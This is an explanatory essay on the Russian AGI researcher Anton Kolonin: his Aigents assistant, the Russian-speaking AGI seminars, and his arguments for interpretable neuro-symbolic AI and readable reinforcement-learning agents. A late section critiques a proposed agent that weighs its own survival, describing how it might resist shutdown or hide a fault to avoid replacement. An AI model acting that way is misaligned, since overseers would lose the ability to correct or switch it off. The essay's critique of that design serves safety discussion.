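# Anton Kolonin's work on artificial general intelligence and the Russian-speaking AGI community

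## Anton Kolonin, Aigents and the Russian-speaking AGI community

Anton Kolonin is a computer scientist in Novosibirsk, Russia. He works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can pursue complex goals in many environments, including ones it wasn't built for. He founded Aigents, a software project whose main product is a personal assistant that follows news and online conversations for its user. He has also worked as an architect for SingularityNET, an international AI project, and teaches at Novosibirsk State University. He moderates online seminars for Russian-speaking AGI developers.

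The best-known results in AI come from very large neural networks, but Kolonin thinks people should not trust such systems with human lives while nobody can read what they have learned. He wants developers to be able to inspect a system's knowledge before anyone uses it, and he has spent years building small systems that allow this. He also takes part in a Russian-language discussion of AGI that seldom reaches English-speaking readers.

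### Neural networks, symbols and rewards

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, with numerical weights on the links between them. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs fit the data. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM can store a great deal of knowledge, but it does so in billions of weights, few of which a person can interpret individually.

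Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements, rules or graphs that people can read. Kolonin (2020), in *От узкого и слабого к сильному и общему* ("From narrow and weak to strong and general"), a talk at the Russian conference OpenTalks.AI, compared the symbolic and neural approaches using the example of a horse. In the symbolic version, a thing is a horse if it has hooves and a tail and is either brown or both black and white. In the neural version, the same features feed into summing units through links with weights such as 0.5 and 1.0. Kolonin wrote "Explain" and "Transfer" between the two pictures. The hope is that a system could turn its trained weights into a rule that a person can check, and could also carry knowledge over to a new task without learning it from scratch. Researchers call a design that combines both approaches a neuro-symbolic architecture. The example has only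 five features, and writing such a rule for millions of features is much harder.

A knowledge graph, which Kolonin also calls an "ontology", is a network of named things and the relations between them. One of his slides from the same talk groups acetaminophen, Tylenol and aspirin under the heading "drug", and links that heading through verbs like "reduce" and "treat" to complaints such as existential anxiety and a head cold. A program with this graph can recognise the same claim in many wordings, and a pharmacist could correct the graph by hand.

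Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from rewards and penalties. A program learning the video game Breakout this way scores a point when the ball breaks a brick, and must work out which of its earlier paddle moves earned the point. Kolonin (2026) tested his latest learning model on Breakout in *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*.

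### Career and affiliations

Kolonin is a candidate of technical sciences, a degree roughly equivalent to a PhD, according to *Kolonin Anton Germanovich*, his entry on the Russian mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru. Before Aigents he had a project called Webstructor, which dealt with software agents, or programs that act on a user's behalf. He still linked to its site in *Interpretable Natural Language Processing* (Kolonin, 2021).

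In 2015 Kolonin published a computable model of how people form beliefs from the beliefs and decisions of those around them. The model contained the ideas behind his later agents, and he had personalised search and social media in mind as uses. *Cognitive architecture and behavioral model based on social evidence and resource constraints* (Kolonin, 2026) returns to the model at length. In it, he traces his motivation to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early writing on AI that shares human values, a concern people now call alignment.

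He was teaching in Novosibirsk by the late 2010s. Pavlovskiy (2017), in *Research topics 2017*, listed four subjects that Kolonin offered in the university's big data workshop:

- a way for a network of computers to reach agreement by relying on the participants' reputations;
- finding opinion leaders from online messages;
- extracting emotional context from the same kind of data;
- learning the patterns and grammar of a language without labelled examples.

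His work over the next decade largely followed this list. Novosibirsk State University's record of his publications from 2023 to 2026 includes a reputation analysis of Bitcoin talk on Twitter, written with A. Saxena, and a paper with Z. Hou on sentiment and text segmentation in Chinese. It also includes two papers on detecting cognitive distortions, the skewed habits of thought that therapists look for, one with Anna Arinicheva and the other with S. Bobo. The reading list for the university's course *Social intelligence technologies or Social Computing* includes several of his papers on social networks and reputation.

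Kolonin (2020), in *Controlled Language and Baby Turing Test for General Conversational Intelligence*, listed his affiliations as Aigents, the SingularityNET Foundation and the university. According to Aigents (2021), he was then founder of Aigents, "AI and Blockchain Architect" at the SingularityNET Foundation, and senior lecturer and lead specialist at the university. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, March 2026) still lists all three affiliations for him, but his article on social evidence, published on 5 March 2026, lists only the university's Artificial Intelligence Research Center and SingularityNET.

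As of March 2026, then, he was still with all three, though he does not name them all in every paper. *Вычислительная концепция психики* (Колонин and Крюков, 2025), the earlier Russian version of the paper on the psyche, listed only his university affiliation in September 2025. Six months later, he listed SingularityNET again.

### Aigents, the personal agent

Aigents is meant for people who have too many websites, channels and group chats to follow. Aigents described how the service works in a post from about 2019, *Aigents on Messengers*. The user registers with an email address, lists sites to watch and topics of interest, and chooses where to receive alerts. The agent checks the pages for new text that matches those topics and sends it through Telegram, Slack, Facebook Messenger or email. The user can also add the agent's bot to a group chat, where it watches the conversation and reports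 anything relevant in a private message. Users control it with short commands in near-English, such as "my email notification true".

Kolonin says the current version of the agent also learns from its user's activity on services like Reddit, Twitter, Telegram and the Ethereum blockchain, which it connects to through their official interfaces. It builds a knowledge graph of the user's beliefs, contacts and interactions from what the user endorses there, and uses the graph to recommend content. Kolonin acknowledges that a psychologist could use a model of what someone believes, and whom they believe, to get a patient to stop smoking, and that an advertiser or a political party could use the same techniques to change people's minds.

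The company addresses privacy concerns by making its code open source. Anyone can inspect the code for hidden data collection or run the bots on a private server. This is a stronger assurance than a privacy policy, though mainly for the few users who can read the code or host it. It does less for the other members of a monitored chat, who may never have signed up. Aigents now looks more like a long-running research project than a consumer product. Kolonin's 2026 article presents it as current work, but the release it cites dates from 2021.

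Kolonin has also used Aigents to illustrate his general theory. In the 2020 talk he defined general intelligence, following the researchers Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, as reaching complex goals in different complex environments with limited resources and minimal risk. His slide compared Aigents to an animal. An animal seeks food and a mate and tries not to die, while Aigents seeks information with limited processor time and memory and has to avoid being banned by the websites it visits. The sites' error messages, such as "Too many requests", correspond to predators. The comparison is charming but slightly generous, since a program that watches web pages meets far less variety than an animal does.

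In the same slides, he listed eleven frontiers for AI that he considered unsolved in February 2020. He marked progress in 2019 beside three of them: neuro-symbolic integration, explainable AI, and transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another). He also listed generative models, which produce text and images, but did not mark progress there. OpenAI published GPT-3 about three months later.

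### SingularityNET and the control of AI

Goertzel also leads SingularityNET, which aims to create a decentralised network where developers offer AI services to customers and to one another's programs, and no single company owns the marketplace. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, handles the payments. Without an owner, the marketplace has nobody to vet the sellers. Kolonin's work on reputation systems is one response to this problem. These systems compute how far to trust each participant from the ratings and dealings of the others.

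Kolonin's criticism of the alternative provides a political case for such a network. In a late 2021 review of AI trends for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Kolonin (2021) argued that the benefits of mass AI use go to global corporations and the states that control them. He divided the world's online population into an American sphere of influence, under Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, and a Chinese one, under Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. In his account, these companies seek profit for their majority shareholders, and the states behind them want to keep ruling elites in power. He expected their capacity for manipulation to grow with the AI at their disposal. His cautionary example was OpenAI, which began as an open, public-minded project, then closed its source code and came to depend on Microsoft's money.

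Although Kolonin signed that review as SingularityNET's architect, he does not include a decentralised network among its remedies. His recommendations are for governments and developers, and include a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Decentralisation would address only part of his concern. It changes who owns AI services, but a developer could still use an open network to sell a model whose workings people cannot interpret.

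### The Russian-speaking community

The community of Russian-speaking AGI developers formed around a Telegram group and a Facebook group, both named "agirussia". Kolonin listed their addresses on the last slide of his OpenTalks.AI talk. In 2020 the community added weekly online seminars, on Thursdays at 18:00 Moscow time. *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*, an announcement from that year, describes the format. A seminar lasts two hours or a little more. Usually one speaker gives a report of an hour to an hour and a half, followed by up to an hour of discussion. A session can also be a round table, for which the moderator sets the rules. Whoever proposes a session normally supplies the video link and moderates. The organisers post the programme on Facebook and put recordings on the YouTube channel of the Siberian School of Artificial Intelligence. In his late-2021 review, Kolonin reported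 that the seminars were still weekly.

The session of 17 September 2020 illustrates who takes part. The community held it jointly with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers, and Kolonin moderated. Albert Efimov of Sberbank spoke on a "post-Turing" methodology for intelligent robots, and his colleagues Andrey Chertok, Dmitry Salikhov and Tatiana Shavrina spoke on how to measure progress towards AGI. Sergey Markov, from the bank's devices company, led a discussion of an article on how to tell when AGI is close enough for one huge, well-funded programme, a "Manhattan Project", to reach it. Kolonin and others in the community favoured quite different designs from these speakers, who came from a large company with systems to build.

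A round table in the same year discussed consciousness. According to Kolonin's review, the participants disagreed about whether anyone can give an artificial system consciousness at all, and whether it would be wise to. The neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin had addressed the second question in 2018, when he said that people should study consciousness in order to keep AI from acquiring it. Kolonin reports that the round table named "multimodal" behaviour as one of the first requirements for consciousness, meaning that a system combines text, images, video and sound, ties each to the surrounding reality, and forms a coherent picture of the world. This is a weak test, since a system could plausibly meet it without any inner experience. It is more reasonable as a necessary condition, but AI systems have since learned to handle all these kinds of data, so it no longer rules out very much.

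The groups' stated subjects include how to build AGI, whether it can be built, and the ethical, legal, social and "existential" issues it raises. None of the three talks in September 2020 had safety as its announced topic. Markov's was the most relevant to safety, because a society that cannot tell how close AGI is will struggle to prepare for it. Judging by the programme, this seems to be a community of builders who also discuss risk.

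In the 2021 review, Kolonin mentions a Russian-language book on strong AI, another name for AGI, as a sign that the subject had become respectable. He credits the book to "a team of Russian-speaking researchers and developers" and does not present himself as one of them.

### The AGI conferences

Kolonin's main international venue is the conference series on artificial general intelligence, which the AGI Society has organised since 2008. The series has long been open to symbolic and neuro-symbolic designs. In his review, Kolonin noted with some pride that a Novosibirsk group had won a prize at the 2020 meeting for the best cognitive architecture (the overall plan for a thinking system).

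In the same review he told readers to expect the 2022 conference in St Petersburg. It took place in Seattle instead, on 19–22 August 2022, according to the published proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2023). The editors do not explain the change in their preface. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, which probably made a meeting in St Petersburg impossible for many would-be attendees.

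Russian researchers remained involved in the series after the change of venue. Denis Ponomaryov of Novosibirsk co-edited the volume, and the programme committee had five members from Russian institutions. Kolonin also sat on the committee, under another affiliation, SingularityDAO, a cryptocurrency-finance offshoot of SingularityNET. He also had three papers in the volume. Two dealt with financial markets, and he wrote the third, *Brain Principles Programming*, with Evgenii Vityaev, Andrey Kurpatov and Artem Molchanov.

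His most regular contribution has been a workshop on interpretable natural language processing, or software that handles human language in a way people can follow. He organised the first with Vignav Ramesh, an intern at SingularityNET, for the 2021 conference in Palo Alto. On its page, Aigents justified the workshop by saying that few AGI designs could understand language and that nearly all language software depended on specialised, hand-written rules. The second claim was already strange in 2021, a year after GPT-3, and Kolonin left it unchanged when he announced the 2024 workshop.

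The workshop returned in Seattle in 2022 and in Stockholm in June 2023, where, according to Aigents, Patrick Hammer and Peter Isaev demonstrated NARS-GPT, which combines a symbolic reasoning system with an LLM. For 2024, the AGI Conference gave Kolonin two and a half hours on its schedule. *Приглашаем на воркшоп в рамках конференции AGI-2024* (Kolonin, 2024) invited members of the "AGI in Russian" mailing list. By then, the programme clearly included neural language systems. Ivan Bondarenko spoke on transferring knowledge into a neural network, and Victor Nosko presented a detector for hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make confidently. Arinicheva presented her work with Kolonin on cognitive distortions.

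## General intelligence, language models and the case for readable AI

Kolonin has made his case to general readers mostly through the Russian International Affairs Council, the think tank that published his 2021 review. Its author page for him, *Anton Kolonin*, lists six articles and a working paper from 2018. Two arguments recur in them. The first starts from a definition of general intelligence and concludes that LLMs fall short of it. The second is about safety and has held up better. Kolonin himself points out that it doesn't depend on the definition.

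### A definition with no people in it

Kolonin defined general intelligence as reaching complex goals in complex environments with limited resources, and by late 2022 he was calling this definition "canonical". He based it on the work of the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as well as Goertzel and Wang. In *Challenges for LLM/GPT to achieve AGI* (2024), he added that the system must adapt when its environment changes and learn new behaviour in new environments, and much of his case against LLMs depends on these requirements.

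Other writers usually define AGI by comparison with people. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complained that definitions range from human-level intelligence to skill at economically useful thinking to a new form of superintelligent life. Kolonin's definition doesn't mention people. In a 2021 talk, he suggested a single-celled organism as one candidate for the simplest natural system that satisfies it.

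So intelligence comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't settle where AGI begins. In the 2018 working paper, Kolonin had ranked AI in four levels. Weak AI does one task. Adaptive AI picks up knowledge that its makers didn't put in. General AI adapts well enough to do very different kinds of work with suitable training, and human-level AI learns the same skills as a person in a comparable time. The levels above weak AI are based on learning rather than performance, so a program could prove a hard theorem and still rank low.

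The 2024 article also restates the definition as an optimisation problem, which means finding the choices that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The problem has many inputs and outputs, any of them can change, and the system must keep its use of time and energy low. A delivery robot, for example, has to weigh parcels delivered against battery charge. Kolonin and Krykov wrote the trade-off as a formula. The agent has a list *x* of how important each of its needs is, and a list *y* of how unsatisfied each need is at the moment. The reward for a step is

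r = x · (y before − y after),

or the drop in each need's dissatisfaction, multiplied by that need's importance and added up. Suppose a step cuts the robot's parcel shortfall by 0.5 and raises its battery shortfall by 1. With weights of 0.8 for parcels and 0.2 for the battery, the reward is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With equal weights of 0.5 it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the same step counts as a mistake.

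This causes a difficulty for Kolonin. Once energy is one need among several, somebody has to decide how much weight to give it. A system that uses a huge amount of electricity to find a cure for cancer may score very well, so high energy use alone can't show that a system lacks intelligence.

### The case against language models

Kolonin conceded in 2024 that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. He considered this a real achievement, unlike the 2014 success of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with hand-written dialogue logic. But he denied that ChatGPT was close to general intelligence, mainly because an LLM stops learning when its training ends.

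He wrote that training ChatGPT takes over a month on a cluster of graphics processors, or more than 300 years on a single card. He then claimed that developers have to start from scratch to add a large new body of material. This was wrong even in 2024. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers can also freeze those weights and train a small set of extra ones.

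Kolonin made a better argument in an earlier article, *Is it Time for Neuro-Symbolic Integration?* He described catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A vision system trained to spot pedestrians in a city may start to confuse them with small roadside trees after it learns to spot cows and dogs in the country. Forgetting is a drawback of fine-tuning, but a much smaller one than having to retrain the network from scratch.

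LLMs also learn within a prompt: after a few examples of an unfamiliar task, a model can often do the next one correctly with no change to its weights. Kolonin replies that this learning doesn't last. He says that new text replaces the old once a session exceeds its length limit and the model retains none of it, whereas human short-term memory gradually feeds long-term memory. This was a fair description of most chatbots at the time.

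However, agents built on LLMs now keep notes. *FLEX* (2025) describes agents that store their experience outside the model's weights as human-readable text. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, discuss groups of agents with lasting memories and a shared stock of tools and skills that the agents can extend. Kolonin's definition is about whether a system reaches its goals, regardless of where it stores what it has learned, so an agent can meet it even if the LLM inside stays static.

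He seems to have moved partly towards this view. In March 2026 Kolonin and Krykov compared the four layers of memory in their design with an LLM that looks things up in a database. The database corresponds to long-term memory, the LLM to the learned model, the context window (the text the LLM can take in at once) to short-term memory, and the prompt to the focus of attention. In their comparison, developers use the database's logs to retrain the LLM from time to time.

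Kolonin's complaint about cost is harder to assess. He wrote in 2024 that running models like ChatGPT takes as much energy as cryptocurrency mining, but gave no figures. A year earlier, he had written that a chatbot's answer costs about ten times as much as an ordinary web search. That comparison is more useful, although a web search leaves the user to find the answer in the results. LLMs are expensive, but this counts against their intelligence only if energy use is given a large weight in measuring it.

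Kolonin attributes hallucinations to gaps in the training data. He noted that larger models hallucinate less and that companies try to prevent hallucinations with knowledge graphs. His example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company, which uses graphs to mark up training data, add relevant facts to prompts and filter the answers. People build these graphs by hand, so the success of neural networks has led developers back to symbolic AI's old problem of where to get structured knowledge.

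It's a good point, but graphs aren't the only remedy. An LLM can also consult a document, run a program or submit a proof to a checker. People don't have to write every rule either. In an example from *AGEL-Comp* (2026), an agent sees a shiny coin beside a fire, carries out its plan and loses 50 health points. It then works out the cause and adds a logical rule to its model of the world. A rule about fire is much simpler than a medical knowledge graph, but Kolonin expected progress in building graphs automatically, which he called one of the next frontiers.

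Some of his harsher remarks were too sweeping. In 2021 he described the largest networks as fast, expensive associative memories that could not build causal models of the world or adapt without manual tuning. Yet MuZero, a neural-network system from 2020 that Kolonin discusses in his Breakout paper, plans its moves with a model of the game that it learned by playing. It shows that a neural network can learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, although MuZero is not a language model.

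In 2023 he reported another objection from the community's seminars, that chatbots can't set goals and only react to requests. LLM agents have since become less passive, and those that Najarro and colleagues discuss can act unprompted. But a system can act unprompted and still pursue a goal that somebody gave it.

In March 2026, Kolonin and Krykov still wrote that intelligence exists only in living systems. Their learning formula combines how far a step satisfies the agent's needs, how well the outcome matches its expectations, and how much energy it uses. In their view, the classical way of training a language model covers only expectations. But developers now also train LLMs with rewards, which brings in something like needs. In October, Kolonin reviewed reinforcement learning with deep neural networks and accepted that it had far surpassed people at video games, but he objected that people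 can't interpret or trust what such systems have learned.

### Checking an AI before anyone uses it

That objection is the basis of his safety argument. In the article on neuro-symbolic integration, Kolonin gave the examples of a refused loan, a dangerous operation and a missile that a neural network launches at a civilian plane. A bank can explain a refused loan afterwards and reverse it if the reason was bad, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. In 2021 he observed that late explanations don't bring back the dead. People should therefore examine what a system has learned before they use it. They can do this with explicit rules and graphs, but deep networks are much better at learning from raw data, so Kolonin wants to combine the two.

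At first he used "explainable AI" for both kinds of openness, but later he separated them. Explainable AI gives reasons for a decision after making it, while interpretable AI holds knowledge that people can read and check in advance. He suspects that explainable AI mostly helps companies with legal problems, because they can generate a satisfactory explanation wherever the law demands one. On a slide in his 2021 talk, an imagined user questions a neural network's advice and learns only that the model's training made it answer that way, and that correcting it will take more training data.

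In October 2026 Kolonin also distinguished local from global interpretability. A system is locally interpretable if people can trace a particular action to the remembered situations behind it, and globally interpretable if they can study the whole model for patterns. Checking a system before use requires global interpretability, because there is no action to trace yet.

People can also check a system in advance by testing it, even if they can't read how it works. Doctors recommend acetaminophen, the drug in Kolonin's example graph, based on trials that measured its effects, although researchers still debate how it relieves pain. Hospitals could test a diagnostic AI in the same way. Banning every opaque system would also have drawbacks. Kolonin acknowledged during the Covid-19 pandemic that such restrictions could keep AI out of mass diagnosis when there was a desperate shortage of skilled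 staff.

Testing mostly shows how a system behaves in conditions like those of the test. Kolonin described a network that has seen only standard photographs of elephants and whales, and mistakes a stranded whale for an elephant. A tester who never thought of stranded whales would miss the error, but someone who could read the rule "large, grey and on land means elephant" would probably catch it. I think he is right that testing is not enough for rare and irreversible mistakes, and reading the system's rules would be a valuable addition.

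### Vertical and horizontal designs

In his 2021 review, Kolonin described two ways to combine neural networks with symbolic systems. In a vertical design, neural networks at the bottom turn sound and images into recognised objects, and a symbolic system at the top reasons about them and decides what to do. For the symbolic system, he suggested Vityaev's Discovery or Goertzel's OpenCog, which use probabilistic logic, or Wang's NARS. In a hospital, a network might mark a suspicious patch on a scan, and readable rules might then determine whether the patient needs a biopsy. A doctor could check the rules but couldn't see why the network marked that patch.

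A horizontal design holds the same knowledge in two forms, as in Kolonin's example of the horse. The network responds quickly, and the logical system holds an explicit version that people can correct and load back into the network. The two also work independently, compete and share their experience. This could let people inspect the network's perception, if the translation is accurate. If the written rule leaves out something that the network relies on, inspectors will approve a rule that the network doesn't follow.

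Kolonin and Krykov believe that translation in both directions is possible. They cite "tensor logic", a notation the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposed in 2025, which can express both neural networks and symbolic logic. A common notation would help, but rewriting a network with a billion weights in that notation doesn't by itself make the network readable.

Kolonin often explains the horizontal design using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems. He identifies neural networks with System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and symbolic AI with System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The comparison is a decent reason to want both, but it gives little support to the safety argument, because Kahneman's distinction is about speed and effort, and no one can directly inspect what a person's System 2 has stored.

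It also raises a puzzle that Kolonin noticed himself. He recommends symbolic methods because they use few resources, yet System 2 is slow and uses many. He answers that human logic has to run on the brain's associative machinery, while a computer can run logic directly. This may be true of small problems, but in the working paper that includes Kolonin's 2018 essay, D. R. Sheftelovich noted that no known method of logical inference does much better than trying every possible chain of steps, and the number of chains grows very quickly.

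### The limits of readable knowledge

A system whose knowledge people can read may still have harmful goals, as an autonomous weapon with readable targeting rules would. In 2018, Kolonin warned that even a household or industrial system might set goals that conflict with people's and pursue them with greater speed and foresight. He thought that researchers had not grasped the scale of this threat. He proposed programming such systems with values instead of rules, and controlling their goals instead of their actions.

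The list *x* in the later formula partly achieves this, since the builder can set the weights and an inspector can read them. But Kolonin and Krykov allow the weights to change over the long term, partly under social pressure, so an inspection before use could become outdated. In 2023 Kolonin asked how much goal-setting people can safely delegate to AI, but did not answer the question.

Nobody will read all the links in a graph of ten million, even though each one is readable. Kolonin suggests using software to find patterns in the graph and dropping the links with little evidence behind them. Dropping links would make the graph easier to read, but it would also remove rare cases, which are often what a safety inspector most needs to see. His Breakout program also gets its readable features from code that he wrote for that one game, as he admits, so it depends on the same kind of manual work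 as Palantir's graphs.

Najarro and colleagues see a different route to readable AI, in which LLM agents work together in ordinary language and leave a record that people can inspect. The record contains the agents' messages to one another, but not necessarily their reasons for writing them.

### Timelines, weapons and national control

Kolonin has been more certain that AGI will come than when it will come. In 2018 he reported expert estimates that ranged from about ten years to several decades. He considered strong AI an inevitable stage of evolution unless civilisation perishes first. He also saw it as humanity's eventual salvation, because he thought only non-biological forms of information could outlast the Solar System. His 2020 timeline ended in the year "20??". By spring 2023 he thought that building AI that overtakes most people in cognitive ability looked much more realistic than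 it had a year before. In 2024 he discussed Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence within three years, but noted that researchers' predictions still varied widely.

The Russian-speaking AGI community was divided too. In a 2023 poll that Kolonin reported, 37% of respondents called GPT an integral part of AGI that still lacked more important things, and 24% called it a dead end. Only 3% thought it was already AGI. In another poll, on banning networks smarter than GPT-4, the most common answer was that bans wouldn't help, with 30%. These were informal Telegram polls, so they are weak evidence of opinion outside the group.

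In 2018 Kolonin proposed open-source AI and international rules that would let public bodies and private individuals audit algorithms. He named Aigents and SingularityNET as examples of the right approach, and he had a stake in both. He also wanted an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with monitoring to enforce it. He gave the example of assassination drones that people could 3D-print.

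Kolonin repeated the call for a ban in 2021, but by late 2022 he considered a ban "almost impossible" until the war in Ukraine ended and states rebuilt the international security system. Drones that can operate despite jamming had become too valuable to give up. His own research goals make the problem worse, because a drone can't carry a data centre and so would benefit from the small, efficient AI he wants to build. He acknowledged in 2023 that such work could lead to compact autonomous weapons.

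Kolonin thinks developers should adapt AI's ethics to each country. He considers Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics useless where any choice will hurt someone, as in some road accidents, and he cites research showing that moral intuitions differ between cultures. He would therefore have developers build the "core values" of each market into the base of the system's knowledge graph. But countries don't have a single set of values, and a government could easily present its own as the nation's, so his warnings about ruling elites apply here too. If the graph were readable and the government allowed access to it, citizens could at least see which values had been included.

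He also wants countries to control their own computing. In 2021 he urged Russia to close the gap with the United States and China by developing its own software, hardware and training data, though he saw its best chance of a breakthrough in interpretable and neuro-symbolic AI. In 2024 he argued that AGI should run on a user's smartphone, or at least on a company server inside the country, so that people would not depend on a foreign cloud that a political dispute could cut off. Models with downloadable weights already meet part of this need, since a company can run them on its own machines, but it still has to obtain the chips.

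## Learning from experience with a readable model

Kolonin has used two games to test whether a program can learn from experience and still store its knowledge in a form people can read. The games are Breakout and a single-player ping-pong in which the player moves a racket to keep a ball bouncing off the opposite wall. He presented the basic design at the 2021 AGI conference, and in 2025 and 2026 he and Krykov built it into a broader theory of the mind.

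### How the agent learns

At every moment the agent records a state, which is a list of what it senses, any reward or penalty it has just received, and the action it has just taken. In Kolonin's Breakout program, learning works as follows:

1. The agent treats its last two states as its current situation. It needs two because a single state doesn't show which way the ball is moving.
2. It keeps a history of which state followed each situation.
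3. When a reward or penalty arrives, the agent copies the history since the previous one into a transition graph, with a link from each situation to the state that followed. It adds 1 to each link's evidence count, which records how often this has happened. It also raises each link's utility after a reward, or lowers it after a penalty.
4. To choose a move, the agent looks up its current situation in the graph, picks the best-rated next state, and takes the action recorded in that state.

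If the agent has never met exactly this situation, it uses the most similar one in memory, provided the match is close enough. If it finds nothing suitable, it moves at random.

People can read what such an agent has learned only if its states consist of things they recognise. On slides from February 2021, Kolonin gave two versions of the same ping-pong memory. In the "functional" version, the ball is at the top left, the racket is on the left, there is no reward, and the agent moves right. The "discrete" version lists the coordinates of two lit pixels instead. It is just as explicit, but few people could tell what it means. In this game, the agent learned about equally fast with either version, and the functional one needed much less time and energy to run.

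### Global feedback and Q-learning

Kolonin updates utilities with a rule he calls global feedback, in which a reward or penalty changes the value of every earlier step in the episode equally. He contrasts it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method in which value spreads backwards from the reward one step at a time.

Suppose an episode has four steps and ends in a reward of 1, and the agent repeats it exactly. In a simple form of Q-learning, the new value of a step is the reward it brings plus 0.9 times the value of the best next step. The values of the four steps then develop like this:

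| Episodes completed | Q-learning | Global feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.9, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Global feedback gives the first step value at once, whereas Q-learning gives it none until the fourth episode. This is an advantage when rewards are rare or late, but useless steps also get full credit. If the agent moves away from the ball in step 2 and back in step 3, both moves gain as much as the final hit. This can even out over many episodes, because bad moves should also appear in episodes that end in penalties. Global feedback also gives the agent no reason to prefer a quick route to a reward over a slow one.

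The example exaggerates the difference for modern versions of Q-learning. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) combined Q-learning with a neural network they called a deep Q-network (DQN). They trained it repeatedly on randomly chosen memories, so value could spread back to earlier moves without the agent playing them again.

Kolonin's agent can rate a link by its utility alone or by its utility multiplied by its evidence count. Suppose each reward adds 1 to utility and each penalty subtracts 1. Link A has led to three rewards and no penalties, so its utility is 3 and its count is 3. Link B has led to ten rewards and eight penalties, so its utility is 2 and its count is 18. The agent chooses A if it uses utility alone (3 against 2), but B if it uses the product (36 against 9), even though B has led to a penalty almost half the time.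 Kolonin tried both rules in Breakout and kept the one that uses utility alone.

Under either rule, the agent rates each possible next state separately and doesn't add up all the outcomes of an action. If moving left has sometimes led to an excellent state but more often to a terrible one, the agent may pick the excellent state and move left. This probably does little harm in Breakout, where the ball moves predictably, but it would be a serious weakness outside simple games, such as in choosing a medical treatment.

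### A model of the psyche

In their March 2026 paper, Kolonin and Krykov describe the psyche as an operating system for a living or artificial agent, and intelligence as the part that makes decisions. The agent's state consists of its needs, sensations and actions. An agent can complete a goal, such as delivering a parcel, but a need, such as the need for energy, never ends.

Kolonin and Krykov define motivation as *z* = *x* · *y*, using the same lists of each need's importance (*x*) and dissatisfaction (*y*) as in their reward formula. Suppose the delivery robot's needs have an importance of 0.8 for parcels and 0.2 for its battery, and a dissatisfaction of 0.5 for parcels and 1 for the battery. Multiplying the two numbers for each need gives 0.4 for parcels and 0.2 for the battery, so the robot should deliver parcels first. They call *z* a vector, or list of numbers, but also a scalar product,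 which would be the sum of these results, 0.6. The list is more useful because the total doesn't show which need to satisfy.

The list *x* is the agent's "personality profile". Part of it may be built in, like genes, and part may come from long experience, like culture. It also sets how willing the agent is to risk a loss for a gain. The treatment of risk follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people weigh gains against losses.

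The agent learns the utility of moving from a sequence of states to a new state through the function

*U* = *L*(*x* · (*y* before − *y* after), expected state − actual state, *E*).

The terms are the reward, the error in the agent's expectation, and the energy *E* it used. Kolonin and Krykov don't specify how *L* combines them, including how to weigh energy use against correct prediction. The Breakout program uses only rewards and penalties.

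The design's four layers of memory are long-term memory, the model, short-term memory and the focus of attention. Long-term memory is a log of the agent's experience, from which the agent may delete old or untrustworthy entries. The model, either a neural network or a readable graph, summarises that log. Keeping the log should prevent catastrophic forgetting, since the agent can rebuild its model from the original evidence. The 2026 version adds this layered memory to the motivation formula and experiment that Колонин and Крюков had already published in their Russian paper of September 2025.

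### Rewards and penalties in ping-pong

In a small experiment, Kolonin and Krykov gave a ping-pong agent four needs: getting rewards for bouncing the ball, avoiding penalties for missing it, novelty, and predictability. They measured all four but varied the weights of only the first two.

When penalties counted as much as rewards, the agent learned more slowly. With some models, board layouts and reward delays, it never learned to play. When rewards counted for more than penalties, it learned in every condition. Kolonin and Krykov explain that penalties discouraged the agent from trying new strategies. They don't report scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

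Global feedback probably makes this problem worse. An untrained agent misses most balls, and each miss lowers the value of every move before it, including useful ones. Suppose a useful move occurs in five episodes, one ending in a hit and four in misses. With equal weights, its utility is 1 − 4 = −3, and the agent learns to avoid it. If penalties count a fifth as much, its utility is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the agent keeps using it.

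Kolonin had already reported in 2021 that negative global feedback significantly reduced accuracy and could prevent learning. Delayed rewards also reduced accuracy by about 10–15% in those tests. The agent ran much faster with global feedback than an earlier version that remembered whole sequences of behaviour, but it was slightly less accurate.

### An agent that protects itself

Kolonin and Krykov want an artificial agent to minimise "existential risks", meaning threats to the existence of the agent or of the society it belongs to. This makes sense as a description of animals, but it creates a danger in an AI, because people may need to switch the system off. An agent that plans ahead and gives its own survival a high weight has a reason to stop them, perhaps by hiding a fault that would lead its owner to replace it.

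AI safety researchers have long worried that an agent might resist shutdown as a side effect of some other goal, because it can't achieve that goal once it is off. Kolonin and Krykov include self-preservation in the specification of their design. They do not discuss shutdown or human control, which is a serious omission in a proposal for building AGI.

A builder could try to address the problem by giving survival a low weight in *x*, or by making obeying a stop command one of the agent's needs. Kolonin and Krykov also allow hard-coded constraints on which needs, sensations and actions can occur together, and a builder could use these to rule out any movement after a stop command. An inspector could read both the weights and the constraints. But a low weight for survival might not be enough, because an agent that needs energy still has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

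### Breakout on two laptops

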